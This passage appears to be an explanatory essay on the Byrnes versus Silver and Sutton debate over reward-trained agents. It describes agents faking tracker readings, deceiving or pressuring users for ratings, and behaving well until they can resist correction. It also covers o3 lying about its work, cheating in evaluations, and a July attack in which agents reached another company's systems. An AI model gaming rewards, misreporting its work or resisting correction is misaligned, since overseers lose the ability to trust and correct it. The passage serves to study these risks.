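The objection is that an agent can earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If the reward depends on a fitness tracker, for example, the agent can earn as much by faking the readings as by getting the user to exercise. User feedback doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can also get high satisfaction ratings by deceiving or pressuring the user. An agent pursuing its current goal also has a reason to stop people from changing the reward.

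Even a correct reward may not give an agent the intended goal. An agent whose goal is its user's health and one whose goal is good readings from a health tracker earn the same reward as long as neither can tamper with the tracker, so training doesn't favor either. The difference appears when an agent finds a new option, such as a way to tamper with the tracker, and Silver and Sutton want agents to find new options.

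Developers normally handle such problems by watching the agent, correcting the reward and retraining. Byrnes expects this debugging loop to fail eventually. A sufficiently capable agent could behave well until it can resist correction, so the first failure people see might be one they can't reverse.

Byrnes also argues that this kind of training produces indifference to people by default. Innate social drives make most humans care about others, at least to some degree. A reward based on a measurement such as profit or heart rate has no equivalent of these drives, and Byrnes considers it an unsolved technical problem to write a reward function that does.

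Silver and Sutton would reply that people can correct the reward in small steps, as they already do with one another's goals. This works if people notice the problem in time and can still change the agent. Byrnes doubts that either condition will hold for very capable agents, so they disagree largely about whether correction will keep working as agents improve.

In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes was more optimistic about the models of 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes lied about its work, but Byrnes expected companies to fix this soon without any new ideas. Byrnes argued that a model that can learn that correct mathematical answers are good should be able to learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. The essay's warning was about future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central role.

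The evidence from 2026 only partly supports that optimism. Some current models rarely cheat on Gray Swan's tests, but the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Low cheating rates also can't settle the larger dispute, because an agent that behaves well only until it can resist correction would score well on the same tests.

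Zeng and colleagues' repairs are a version of the debugging loop, and they show that weaker models can make checks harder for stronger models to game. Every failed repair in that experiment happened in a sandbox the researchers could reset, but in the July attack, the agents had already reached another company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.
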